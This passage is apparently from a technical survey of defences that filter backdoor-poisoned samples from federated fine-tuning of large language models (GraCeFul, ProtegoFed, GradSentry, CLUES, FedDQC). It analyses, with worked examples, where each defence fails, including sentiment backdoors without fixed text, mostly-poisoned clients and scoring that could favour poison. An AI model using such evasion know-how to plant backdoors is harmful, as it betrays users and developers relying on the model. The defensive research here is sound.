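Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, carried the idea over to gradients with GraCeFul. It applies the discrete cosine transform, or DCT, to each sample's gradient matrix. The DCT rewrites a list of numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{D-1}$ as a sum of waves:

$$\hat x_k = \alpha_k \sum_{n=0}^{D-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2D}\right), \qquad \alpha_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}}, \quad \alpha_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}} \;\text{ for } k \geq 1 .$$

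The coefficient for *k* = 0 reflects the average level of the list, and those for larger *k* reflect faster waves. The coefficients for a constant list and an alternating list, each with four numbers, are as follows.

| List | After the transform |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0, 2.30, 0, 5.54 |

For a matrix, one applies the transform to the columns and then to the rows.

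With these scaling factors, the DCT preserves distances, just as rotating a map doesn't change the distances between towns. The two lists are 8.49 apart both before and after the transform. The distance changes only if some coefficients are discarded. Keeping just the first two reduces it to 6.42.

GraCeFul keeps only the lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies in each direction, or one sixty-fourth of the matrix, and discards the rest. ProtegoFed uses the same transform but keeps every coefficient, so the distances between samples do not change. Clustering on those distances therefore gains nothing from the DCT, and ProtegoFed's good results must come from the gradients themselves.

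The word "frequency" also means something different here. The rows of the output layer follow the numbering of the vocabulary, which is largely arbitrary. Renumbering the tokens would change the frequencies in the gradient matrix but not the model's behaviour. The BERT experiments therefore give no reason to expect poison at any particular frequency of that matrix. Wu and colleagues found that transformed gradients separated poisoned from clean samples better than the model's internal vectors did. They didn't report the same comparison for untransformed gradients, which would have shown whether the DCT helps.

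### GraCeFul on pooled and divided data

After the transform, GraCeFul reduces each sample to 32 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the samples vary most. It then divides the samples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one, on the assumption that an attacker would poison only a small part of the data.

This worked well on pooled data. Wu and colleagues used 3,401 training questions from WebQA or 5,000 from each of three other question sets, with 10% of the samples poisoned. Recall was between 87% and 100%, and the attack success rate was zero after training on the remaining data.

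*ProtegoFed* divided WebQA among ten clients with similar data and the same 10% poisoning ratio. Each client had about 340 samples, 34 of them poisoned, and ran GraCeFul separately. The table compares the results with those for pooled data. I calculated precision from the published recall and F1.

| Model and trigger | Recall, pooled | Recall, ten clients | Precision, ten clients | Attack success rate, ten clients |
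|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rare tokens | 87% | 49% | 14% | 86% |
| Llama, sentence | 89% | 47% | 14% | 92% |
| Vicuna, rare tokens | 89% | 66% | 36% | 40% |
| Vicuna, sentence | 89% | 79% | 63% | 22% |

Precision on the pooled data was 100% in all four cases. With ten clients, precision for Llama was only a little above the 10% expected from flagging samples at random. On one client that Zhao and colleagues plotted, the search missed every poisoned sample, and on another it flagged many clean ones.

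The small number of samples can't be the whole explanation. When the same researchers divided FreebaseQA, another question set, among 25 clients, each client had only 200 samples, 20 of them poisoned. GraCeFul still found every poisoned sample for all four triggers, with F1 between 91% and 96%. On WebQA with 25 clients, its recall was 68% to 83% and its F1 was 32% to 49%. The WebQA clients had even fewer samples, about 136 each, but WebQA is also a harder dataset, as the tests on clean data below confirm.

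Some methods depend heavily on sample size. CUBE, an older method, trains the model on the suspect data for one pass and then clusters the model's internal vectors. In the pooled tests of Llama, it found every poisoned sample but also flagged many clean ones. It found no poisoned samples in the 16 tests with 25 clients.

### The local stage of ProtegoFed

ProtegoFed adapts the search to small clients. Each client runs the local stage once, after receiving the model and before the first round of training:

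1. It computes each sample's gradient for one LoRA matrix, B, in the last layer of the model. At rank 4 this gradient has 16,384 numbers, compared with 131 million for the whole output layer.
2. It applies the DCT and writes the result as one long vector.
3. It reduces the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that links each sample to its nearest neighbours and then draws a map in which linked samples lie close together.
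4. It clusters the points on this map in two ways. Hierarchical clustering starts with every sample on its own and keeps merging the closest groups until two are left. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, decides for itself how many clusters there are, and can leave isolated samples out.
5. It keeps whichever clustering has the higher silhouette score.
6. It presumes that the largest cluster is clean, unless the scores are so low that it treats all the data as clean.

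The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For sample *i*, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other samples in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the samples in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} ,$$

and the score of the clustering is the average over all samples. A sample with $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 4$ has a score of 0.75. With $a_i = 3$ and $b_i = 4$ it has only 0.25, because it lies almost as close to the other cluster as to its own.

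A client keeps all its data if the lower of the two scores is below 0.2 and the higher is below 0.4. With scores of 0.15 and 0.35 it keeps everything, but with 0.25 and 0.35 it filters. These thresholds are weakly justified. Zhao and colleagues cite two works for the lower one, and one of those works is about classifying forest stands. UMAP also tends to pull samples into tight groups, so a score of 0.2 on its map may mean less than the same score on the original data.

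Reducing the number of dimensions before clustering seems necessary, because clustering a small number of samples directly in 16,384 dimensions gave poor results. The number of dimensions after reduction made little difference as long as it was low, and Zhao and colleagues chose two because they are easy to plot.

### Choosing the gradient and the clustering method

The choice of gradient matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues ran ProtegoFed on WebQA with gradients from six parts of the model. I again calculated the precision column from recall and F1.

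| Part of the model | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, matrix B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last layer, matrix A | 36.92% | 13.79% | 8% |
| Middle layer, matrix B | 82.15% | 58.17% | 45% |
| First layer, matrix B | 28.00% | 15.14% | 10% |
| Input layer | 53.85% | 27.28% | 18% |
| Output layer | 76.31% | 59.05% | 48% |

If about 10% of the samples are poisoned, as in the main experiments, the precision for matrix A in the last layer and matrix B in the first layer is the same as for random flagging, so those gradients were practically useless for the search.

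For A there is a simple reason. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix $W_0 + BA$, the gradients for the two LoRA matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G .$$

B starts at zero, so before training the gradient for A is zero for every sample, poisoned or clean. Zhao and colleagues instead blame A's random starting values, but those values can't distort a zero gradient.

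The first layer's B matrix does have a gradient, but it seems to be too far from the output to give a useful signal. The better results for the middle and last layers fit that explanation. The output layer is closest of all, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that its gradient has too many dimensions for a client with few samples. Results on pooled data support them. When Wu and colleagues ran GraCeFul on 5,000 FreebaseQA samples, using either the output layer or the last-layer B matrix removed the backdoor completely.

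The clustering method affects precision more than recall. Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed with parts removed, using poisoning ratios that varied between clients up to 50%. Their results are averages over four datasets and include the later correction with other clients' information.

| Version | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 99.5% | 84.4% |
| Hierarchical clustering only | 99.1% | 76.1% |
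| No silhouette thresholds | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| HDBSCAN only | 97.4% | 58.3% |

All four versions found nearly all the poisoned samples, but they differed widely in how much clean data they discarded. The thresholds are useful, although nobody has shown that 0.2 and 0.4 are the best values.

### Three ways a local search fails

A client may have too few poisoned samples to cluster. With 200 samples and a 10% poisoning ratio, it has only 20 poisoned ones. At 2%, which was enough for a working backdoor when all ten clients were affected, it has four. By default, HDBSCAN usually ignores groups smaller than five. UMAP usually links each sample to 15 neighbours, so at least 12 neighbours of each poisoned sample would be clean, and the four could easily end up mixed in with the clean data on the map. A client can change both settings, but smaller groups are more likely to form by chance. If having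 so few poisoned samples makes the silhouette scores low, ProtegoFed keeps all the data, including the poisoned samples.

**Clean data can form separate groups.** GraCeFul always splits the data into two clusters and deletes one, even when nothing is poisoned. In *GradSentry*, Zhao and colleagues ran it on four entirely clean datasets. It kept 96% of FreebaseQA, 92% of NQ (search queries), 78% of CoQA (conversational questions) and 52% of WebQA. CUBE kept 57% of CoQA. A real client's data may be more varied than any of these question-answering datasets. For example, a clinic with 900 discharge letters and 100 billing questions could lose all its billing questions.

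ProtegoFed's thresholds are meant to prevent this. On clean data, the method lowered the final model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset, although accuracy alone doesn't show how many samples it discarded. The thresholds help only when the groups are poorly separated. Letters and billing questions may well form two distinct clusters with a high silhouette score, in which case the client would delete one.

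A client whose data are mostly poisoned keeps the poisoned cluster, as in the earlier example with 600 poisoned samples at one client. The silhouette score can't be used to detect this error because it is the same whichever cluster the client labels clean, so clearer separation raises the client's confidence even when its choice is wrong.

One test in *ProtegoFed* shows how completely the labels can flip. Zhao and colleagues gave 40% of the clients a poisoning ratio of 10% and the other 60% a ratio of 70%. Suppose that all clients are the same size, that the first group finds all its poison, and that the second group gets every label the wrong way round. Recall would then be

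$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = 8.7\% ,$$

precision would be 18%, and 40% of all samples would have the right label. The local stage alone had a recall of 11%, a precision of 23% and an accuracy of 46%. These are close enough to suggest that most of the heavily poisoned clients separated their samples well and then kept the wrong group. For such a client the remedy is a reliable example of clean data, which other clients may be able to supply. Better clustering would not help.

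### Scoring each sample on its own

GradSentry avoids clusters altogether. It looks at how widely each sample's output-layer gradient spreads over different directions. A matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, measure its strength along each of a set of perpendicular directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides them by their sum to get shares $q_j$, and computes the normalised spectral entropy

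$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j .$$

The score is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned samples tend to have higher scores. The method sets the threshold at the dip between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if it can't find two peaks.

Zhao and colleagues report that GradSentry had a recall of 100% at every poisoning ratio from 1% to 90%. Two clustering methods, GraCeFul and CUBE, had average F1 scores of 50% or less once more than half of the data was poisoned. GradSentry also ran on samples too small for the clustering methods, and it kept 97% of clean data on average when there was no poison. Each test used a single dataset without a federation, but a client searching its own data is in much the same position.

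Precision was lower on WebQA, where over 40% of the flagged samples were clean. The fixed threshold of 0.7 is another weakness for small clients, which are the most likely to need it. The best threshold was about 0.82 for Llama on WebQA and about 0.80 for Vicuna on FreebaseQA, so 0.7 would flag extra clean samples in both cases.

GradSentry's score may also partly reflect the length of the answer rather than poisoning. The gradient formula has one term for each token that counts towards the loss, and a sum of five such terms has at most five non-zero singular values. If only the answer's tokens count, a five-token answer can't have an entropy above log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. Adding a dozen tokens raises the limit to 1. Clean answers in the four datasets were short on average, so the experiments can't rule out this effect. Before relying on GradSentry, a client whose clean answers are whole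 paragraphs should check how many of them it flags.

The best gradient for one method may be useless for another. The gradient of the last-layer B matrix gave ProtegoFed perfect results but led GradSentry to flag almost every sample. At rank 4, this gradient has only four columns and therefore at most four singular values, which leaves little for an entropy score to measure.

### Poison without a fixed answer

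The tests of all three methods varied the trigger, from rare tokens to a biblical style, but nearly always kept the added sentence the same. A backdoor doesn't need a fixed sentence, though. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an attacker can also train a model to express a particular sentiment. For instance, the model might praise a certain company whenever someone asks about it, in words that fit the question.

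Such poisoned samples would share few exact tokens, which would remove the simplest reason for their gradients to be similar. They might still share a weaker signal, since praise uses some words more than others, but clean product reviews contain the same words. The frequency argument is also weaker, because the poisoned samples now pair many questions with many answers. Poison with correct answers, like the James Bond examples of Wan and colleagues, may be even harder to find, because the answers need not be improbable under the model.

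Comparing the answers directly has the same limitation. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues first flag answers that differ greatly from a reference model's. They then cluster the answers by their wording, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data. Poisoned answers form compact groups, which the researchers attribute to the malicious output being consistent.

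*ProtegoFed* comes closest to testing varied answers, in an experiment with one trigger and four different target outputs. Detection recall fell to 62% and precision to about 27%. But even without a defence, the attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attacker who makes the poison harder to detect also makes it harder for the model to learn.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It paired one trigger with four arbitrary outputs, so the model had no way to predict which one to produce. But a language model can learn to give a favourable answer that fits the question, as the sentiment backdoors show. GradSentry's test against an attacker who knows the method doesn't settle the issue either. Zhao and colleagues added harmless text to the questions and varied how much of the correct answer they kept, but they left the malicious sentence in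 place. Recall remained at 100%, which they attribute to the strong pattern that sentence leaves in the gradient. A backdoor without such a sentence would be a much harder test, and training data can also be unsafe without any trigger.

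## Combining client summaries to locate the clean data

A client may separate its poisoned samples from its clean ones perfectly and still delete the wrong group. ProtegoFed reduces this risk by comparing clients. Each client sends the server an average of the samples it presumes clean, and the server looks for the region where most of these averages lie. Each client then keeps whichever of its groups lies in that region. In tests where some clients had mostly poisoned data, this step raised recall from about 50% to nearly 100%. The step works only if clean data look similar at most clients.

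### From local centroids to a global one

The shared stage follows the local search and comes before any training:

1. Each client averages the feature vectors of the samples in its main cluster and sends this centroid to the server.
2. The server reduces the centroids to two dimensions with UMAP and clusters them.
3. The server averages the largest group of centroids and sends the result, the global centroid, to every client.
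4. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as if it were one more sample, then repeats the UMAP reduction and the clustering.
5. The client keeps the cluster that contains the global centroid and deletes its other samples.

If $f_i$ is the feature vector of sample *i*, $G_k$ the main cluster of client *k* and $H$ the largest group of clients, the two averages are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} f_i, \qquad c_g = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} c_k .$$

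In the local search, a client keeps its largest cluster. In step 5 it ignores cluster size, so it can end up keeping a small minority of its samples. The server does use cluster size, but it counts clients rather than samples, so a client with 100 samples has as much influence on the global centroid as one with 10,000. FedAvg would give the second client 100 times the weight. The procedure also relies on clients reporting their centroids honestly.

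The clustering uses the two-dimensional maps, but both averages use the original vectors of 16,384 numbers, where the 500th number means the same thing at every client. Positions on different clients' maps can't be meaningfully averaged, because UMAP builds each map from one client's samples alone and the axes have no fixed meaning. One client's clean samples might lie at (2, 8) and its poisoned samples at (9, 1), while another client's map has the reverse. The server can safely apply UMAP to the centroids because it puts them all on one map.

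The original vectors are comparable only because all clients start from the same LoRA matrices. The gradient for B depends on A's random starting values, so the server sends every client the same A. If each client drew its own, identical training examples would have different feature vectors at different clients. Comparing clients before training also helps because two trained clients can have quite different A and B matrices with the same product.

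### Five clients, one of them mostly poisoned

Suppose a single number describes each sample, near 0 for clean samples and near 10 for poisoned ones. Five clients have 100 samples each, and their poisoning ratios are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. Each client splits its samples into these two groups without error and assumes the larger group is clean.

| Client | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Centroid sent | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples discarded |
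|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The local search finds 75 of the 145 poisoned samples and discards 30 clean ones, so recall is 52% and precision 71%. Client 5 would be better off without the search, which would raise the poisoned share of its training data from 70% to 100%.

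The server receives the centroids 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The largest group contains the four zeros, so the global centroid is 0. Client 5 adds this point to its data. The point falls among the 30 clean samples, so the client keeps those and deletes the other 70. The first four clients make the same choice as before. Recall and precision are now both 100%.

If the server averaged all five centroids instead, it would get 2. That is closer to the clean samples than to the poisoned ones, but no sample lies there, so HDBSCAN could leave the point outside every cluster, and a client would then have no cluster to keep. With two mostly poisoned clients, the average of all five centroids would move to 4, almost halfway between the groups, while the average of the largest group would stay at 0.

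Five centroids are very few to cluster, though. HDBSCAN could not split them with its usual minimum cluster size, so the server would have to rely on hierarchical clustering.

### When clean data differ between clients

Now suppose the clients work in two fields. Clients 1, 2 and 5 are clinics, whose clean samples still lie near 0. Clients 3 and 4 are law firms, whose clean samples lie near another value, *d*. The poisoned samples stay near 10 at every client because the attacker added the same sentence to all of them. The server receives 0, 0, *d*, *d* and 10 and divides them into two groups by repeatedly merging the groups whose averages are closest. At each client, the global centroid joins the nearer group.

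| *d* | Largest group | Global centroid | Silhouette score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 6, 6, 10 | 7.3 | 0.79 | 41% | 22% |
| 8 | 8, 8, 10 | 8.7 | 0.91 | 41% | 22% |

At *d* = 5, the law firms are as close to the clinics as to the poisoned centroid, so either grouping is possible. When *d* is larger, the server groups the law firms with client 5, and the global centroid moves towards the poisoned samples. Clients 1 and 2, which had filtered their data perfectly on their own, then keep 15 poisoned samples between them and delete all 185 clean ones. Recall and precision are both lower than without any correction.

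The server cannot detect the wrong grouping from the silhouette score, which falls as the two fields move apart and then jumps back up when the server switches to that grouping. At *d* = 6 the score is 0.79, about the same as when all clean data are alike.

This failure happens somewhat too easily on a number line, where the law firms' data can differ from the clinics' only by shifting towards the poison or away from it. With 16,384 dimensions, the difference between two fields will usually point in a different direction from the difference between clean and poisoned data. If the two directions are at right angles, the grouping goes wrong only when *d* exceeds 10, meaning the fields differ more from each other than the clinics' clean and poisoned samples do. It would then be the law firms that keep the wrong samples.

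The published results are not enough to determine the real value of *d*. Zhao and colleagues assume that the clients' clean data are only slightly offset from one another, and in each experiment they divided a single question set among the clients. Their tests therefore correspond to the top rows of the table.

### Detection with and without the correction

Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit of the shared stage with two sets of uneven poisoning ratios, both drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. In the first set, they capped the local ratio at 50%, and the correction improved recall and F1 modestly. In the second set, they removed the cap, so some clients had mostly poisoned data. Recall was then only about 50% without the correction and nearly 100% with it.

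The five-client example explains most of this difference. If every client separates its samples perfectly and then keeps the larger group, the recall of the local search is the share of all poisoned samples held by clients whose ratio is below one half:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{local}} = \frac{\sum_{k:\,p_k < 1/2} n_k p_k}{\sum_k n_k p_k} .$$

By this formula, a recall of 50% means about half of the poisoned samples were at clients where they outnumbered the clean ones. With the cap in place, poisoned samples don't outnumber clean ones at any client, so there is much less to correct.

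The correction also reversed the result of the earlier test in which 40% of clients had a poisoning ratio of 10% and the rest had 70%.

| | Recall | Precision | Share of samples labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search only | 11.1% | 22.7% | 45.9% |
| With correction | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The correction worked even though most clients held mostly poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues had split those clients into two equal groups with different triggers and target outputs. The clean centroids therefore came from 40% of the clients and each kind of poisoned centroid from 30%, so the clean centroids were the largest group.

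In all these tests, the correction mainly changes which group a client keeps. Adding one point to a hundred or more samples can hardly change how they group together. If a client's poisoned and clean samples overlap on its map, even a perfect global centroid will not separate them.

That also explains why precision can be low. On NQ, the set of search queries, the complete method without the cap had 98% recall but an F1 of only 68%, so nearly half of the samples it flagged were clean. On WebQA, its F1 was 92%. A client that needs all of its clean data may find the NQ result hard to accept, even though the backdoor is gone.

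### Running costs

On WebQA, ProtegoFed's local search took 12.43 seconds, the server's clustering 0.07 seconds and the local correction 0.39 seconds. These one-time steps together took about 1% of the time needed for 100 rounds of training. Training was then faster than under plain FedAvg because the clients had fewer samples left, and the total time was shorter than without the defence.

The correction repeats the UMAP reduction and the clustering, and it takes well under a second, so most of the 12.43 seconds probably goes into computing a gradient for every sample. That time grows with the number of samples and the size of the model, and WebQA is a small dataset. A client with 100,000 long documents should expect a much longer wait, though its training would also take longer.

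The exchange adds little traffic. Each client sends one centroid and receives one, and a centroid takes up about 65 kilobytes at four bytes per number. An ordinary update for a 7-billion-parameter model contains about 2.1 million numbers, 128 times as many as a centroid, if LoRA adapts two weight matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 4.

If a client leaves during training, the filtering that the others have done remains valid. A client that joins late can use the existing global centroid to correct its own search, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding its centroid to those on the server. However, the new client has to compute its features with the initial parameters, because gradients from the partly trained model would not be comparable with a global centroid from before training, particularly if the model has already learned a backdoor. The server should therefore keep a copy of the initial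 LoRA matrices.

### Setting a common standard with trusted examples

ProtegoFed derives its standard for clean data from the clients, but a server that already has a few trustworthy examples can set one directly. *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Wanru Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) does this with ten "anchor" examples. The server gives each anchor a quality score and sends the average to the clients as a threshold. Each client scores its own samples in the same way and discards those below the threshold.

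Tests of the idea used medical questions and answers deliberately damaged by cutting answers short, deleting words or swapping answers between questions. Some clients had more damaged data than others. The anchor threshold left a lower proportion of damaged samples than a rule that made every client discard the same share of its data. That comparison is not quite conclusive, because a stricter threshold can lower that proportion simply by keeping fewer samples.

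The same group later developed the method further. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CLUES*, score a sample by how much training on it would help the model with a set of trusted validation examples. In its simplest form, the score of sample *z* is

$$S(z) = \sum_{z'} \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t) ,$$

where *z'* runs over the validation examples, $\theta_t$ are the model's parameters at checkpoint *t*, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point. The product of two gradients is positive if a small training step on *z* also reduces the loss on *z'*. Suppose a validation example has the gradient (1, 0). A sample with the gradient (2, 1) contributes 2 to the score, and one with (−1, 2) contributes −1.

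One of their experiments resembles uneven poisoning. Four clients each had 2,000 financial questions and answers, of which 80%, 20%, 10% and 50% respectively were low quality. The published figures treat good data as the class to be found. The figures below are approximate conversions that treat bad data as that class instead.

| How clients choose what to discard | Low-quality samples found | Discarded samples that were low quality |
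|---|---|---|
| Every client discards the same share | 69% | 69% |
| Every client uses a score fixed in advance | 88% | 99% |
| Every client uses the average score of ten anchors | 96% | 99% |

The first row shows how harmful a uniform quota can be. On average, 40% of the data was bad, so each client discarded its 800 lowest-scoring samples. If the scores had ranked every client's samples perfectly, the first client would have discarded 800 of its 1,600 bad samples and kept the other 800. The third would have discarded its 200 bad samples and 600 good ones. Across all four clients, the quota would have removed 2,200 of the 3,200 bad samples, or 69%, which matches the published result. The quota alone can therefore account for all the errors in that row. With a common threshold, the first client can discard most of its data and the third hardly any, much as with the global centroid in ProtegoFed.

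The anchors and validation examples in these experiments came from the same source as the clients' data, which is a demanding requirement. A server coordinating hospitals and law firms would need clean examples from both, and if its ten anchors all came from medicine, good legal samples might fall below the threshold. Zhao, Fan and colleagues did test differences in content, using six clients that each had medical questions in a different language. In federated training, filtering raised the average grade of answers from 0.420 to 0.435 for one model and from 0.440 to 0.477 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains are small, and the test had only 200 questions.

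A server with suitable trusted examples could also compute their average feature vector and use it in place of ProtegoFed's global centroid. The choice of which side counts as clean would then no longer depend on which group of clients is the largest. This combination would still need testing, and CLUES and ProtegoFed use different gradients. CLUES uses those from the first layer because contributions from different samples tended to cancel out in the last layer, which ProtegoFed uses.

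### A threshold without trusted examples

Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, avoid the need for trusted data. They score a sample by how much the question *q* helps the model to predict the answer *a*:

$$\text{IRA}(q, a) = L(a) - L(a \mid q) .$$

$L(a)$ is the model's loss on the answer alone, and $L(a \mid q)$ is its loss on the answer given the question. If adding a question about the capital of France lowers the loss on "Paris" from 4 to 0.5, the instruction-response alignment (IRA) score is 3.5. An answer paired with the wrong question would score near zero or below.

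Each client discards samples that score below a common threshold λ. The federation trains on the highest-scoring samples first, then on lower-scoring ones, and the clients recalculate all scores before each stage. Scoring adds only about 1% to the training time because it needs no gradients.

In the main experiments, half of the samples had swapped answers. After CLUES filtered the data, 93% of the remaining samples were good. The model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 68.1% to 75.1%, about the same as when it was trained on clean data alone. In the same comparison, DataInf, a gradient-based method that compares samples with a validation set, did no better than chance, since only 50% of the samples it kept were good. So not every method that scores gradients against trusted examples works as well as CLUES.

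Someone still has to choose λ. Du and colleagues adjusted it so that all the methods they compared kept the same number of samples, and found that final accuracy was not very sensitive to its value. A real federation has less information for choosing λ because it does not know how much of its data is bad.

| | Source of the common standard | What the federation needs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtegoFed | Largest group of client centroids | Similar clean data at enough clients, and identical starting parameters |
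| CLUES | Average score of ten anchors | Trusted examples from the clients' fields, and some training before the scoring |
| FedDQC | Threshold chosen in advance | A sensible threshold, and new scores at each stage |

### Low quality is not the same as poison

Neither CLUES nor FedDQC was designed to find backdoors, and a poisoned sample can be of high quality by their standards. In the main ProtegoFed tests, a poisoned answer consists of the correct answer *r* followed by a malicious sentence *m*. Its FedDQC score splits into two parts:

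$$\text{IRA} = \big[L(r) - L(r \mid q)\big] + \big[L(m \mid r) - L(m \mid q, r)\big] .$$

The first bracket is the score the sample would have without the malicious sentence. The second is close to zero before training, because a question about France does not make an invitation to click a link any more or less likely. The poisoned sample therefore scores about as well as a clean one.

The score may even rise later, once the model has begun to learn the backdoor, because the trigger in the question then makes the malicious sentence much easier to predict. If the loss on that sentence is 10 without the question and 1 with it, the second bracket adds 9 to the score. FedDQC recalculates the scores during training and uses the highest-scoring samples first, so it could prioritize the remaining poisoned samples. Du and colleagues tested swapped, shortened and garbled answers, which do not have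 this effect. A backdoor that replaces the whole answer with a fixed refusal would be easier for FedDQC to find at the start, since the question does little to help predict the refusal.

CLUES has a similar weakness. Training on the correct part of a poisoned answer helps the model with the trusted examples, and the malicious part may have little effect on them, so the sample can still score well. If the training program averages the loss over all tokens in the answer, the malicious sentence dilutes the score and the sample may fall below the threshold. Detection would then depend more on the length of the malicious sentence than on the harm it does.

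Conversely, ProtegoFed would probably leave in most swapped answers, because they are wrong in many different ways and their gradients are unlikely to form a compact group. A federation that may contain both careless and malicious data needs two separate filters.

Some other methods select data mainly to save time. *FedDDF* (2025) uses a score based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and makes training 1.12 to 2.04 times as fast. *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) chooses samples that represent the different kinds of data a client has. According to the paper, the method may treat low-quality samples as a separate kind of data and select some of them. It could do the same with a small, compact group of poisoned samples. For example, a client might have 1,000 samples in five groups, one of which consists of 20 poisoned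 samples. If it selects ten from each group, its local poisoning ratio rises from 2% to 20%. A client should therefore search for poison before reducing its data this way.

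## When differences between clients help and when they mislead

Comparing clients can expose poisoned samples if the clients have different poisoning ratios but otherwise similar data. If their ratios are the same, comparing their averages won't reveal the poison, and if their clean data differ a lot, the comparison may flag the wrong samples. Even a successful comparison only separates the samples into two groups. Deciding which group is clean takes a further assumption, for example that most clients have more clean data than poisoned data.

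### Subtracting one client from another

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let $\mu_0$ be the mean feature vector of clean samples, $\mu_1$ the mean of poisoned samples, and $s_k$ a shift caused by client *k*'s content, which moves its clean and poisoned samples alike. The average over all the client's samples is

$$\bar f_k = (1-p_k)\,\mu_0 + p_k\,\mu_1 + s_k ,$$

and subtracting client *j* from client *k* gives

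$$\bar f_k - \bar f_j = (p_k - p_j)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + (s_k - s_j) .$$

The first term points from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones, and its length is proportional to the difference in poisoning ratios. The second is the difference in content. (The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio takes its direction from a similar subtraction.)

Suppose two numbers describe each sample, with clean samples centred on (0, 0) and poisoned samples on (10, 0). Client A has 5% poisoned samples and no content shift, so its average is (0.5, 0). Client B has 45% poisoned samples, so its average would be (4.5, 0) without a content shift.

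| Content shift at client B | B minus A | Angle to the poison direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | 0° |
| Small: (0, 1) | (4, 1) | 14° |
| Large: (0, 8) | (4, 8) | 63° |
| Opposite to the poison: (−4, 0) | (0, 0) | None |

The difference still points almost directly at the poison when the shift is small, but it mostly reflects content when the shift is large. A server that relied on it in the second case might flag samples for being about cardiology. In the last row, the content hides the poison completely.

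The difference in ratios, here 0.4, scales down the poison term but not the content term. Clean and poisoned samples are 10 apart, so the poison contributes 4 to the difference between the clients' averages, and a content shift of 4 would be just as large. With ratios of 5% and 10%, the poison would contribute only 0.5, and a content shift of 0.5 would match it. Chance variation could also hide such a small signal. If samples vary along the poison direction with a standard deviation of 5 and each client has 200 of them, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.5.

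When the clients' poisoning ratios are equal, the first term is zero, so comparing the clients' averages doesn't reveal the poison. Clustering the samples within each client can still work, because the poisoned samples are still just as far from the clean ones.

ProtegoFed clusters each client's samples before averaging them, which makes the comparison less sensitive to content. If the local split is perfect, a client's centroid is the average of either only clean samples or only poisoned ones. Clients A and B would both send clean centroids, and neither would need correcting. Two clients with poisoning ratios of 45% and 55% have overall averages only 1 apart, but their centroids are 10 apart because the second client has mistaken its poisoned group for the clean one. A content shift would have to be about 10, instead of 1, to match that difference.

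### Separating whole distributions

Averages discard most of the information in a client's data. Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2017), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, studied what can be learned from whole distributions that mix the same ingredients in different, unknown proportions. With clean data $P_0$ and poisoned data $P_1$ as the ingredients, client *k* has the mixture

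$$\tilde P_k = (1-p_k)\,P_0 + p_k\,P_1 .$$

Two clients with different poisoning ratios are enough to recover both the clean and the poisoned distributions. The method subtracts as much of one client's distribution from the other's as it can without making any probability negative. In a simple example with three types of sample, X occurs only in clean data, Z only in poisoned data, and Y in both.

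| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A, 5% poisoned | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Client B, 45% poisoned | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| A after subtracting B, rescaled to 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B after subtracting A, rescaled to 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Subtracting a ninth of B's distribution from A's brings type Z to zero, and rescaling the remainder gives the clean distribution. Subtracting 11/19 of A's distribution from B's and rescaling gives the poisoned distribution. These two fractions also determine the poisoning ratios, 5% and 45%. Neither client could have worked these out from its own mixture.

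The method requires that neither the clean data distribution nor the poisoned one contains a scaled-down copy of the other. This is plausible when every poisoned answer ends with the same malicious sentence. If the attacker instead trains the model to praise a company in ordinary words, some poisoned samples may look just like clean reviews. The method would then count them as clean and underestimate the poisoning ratio.

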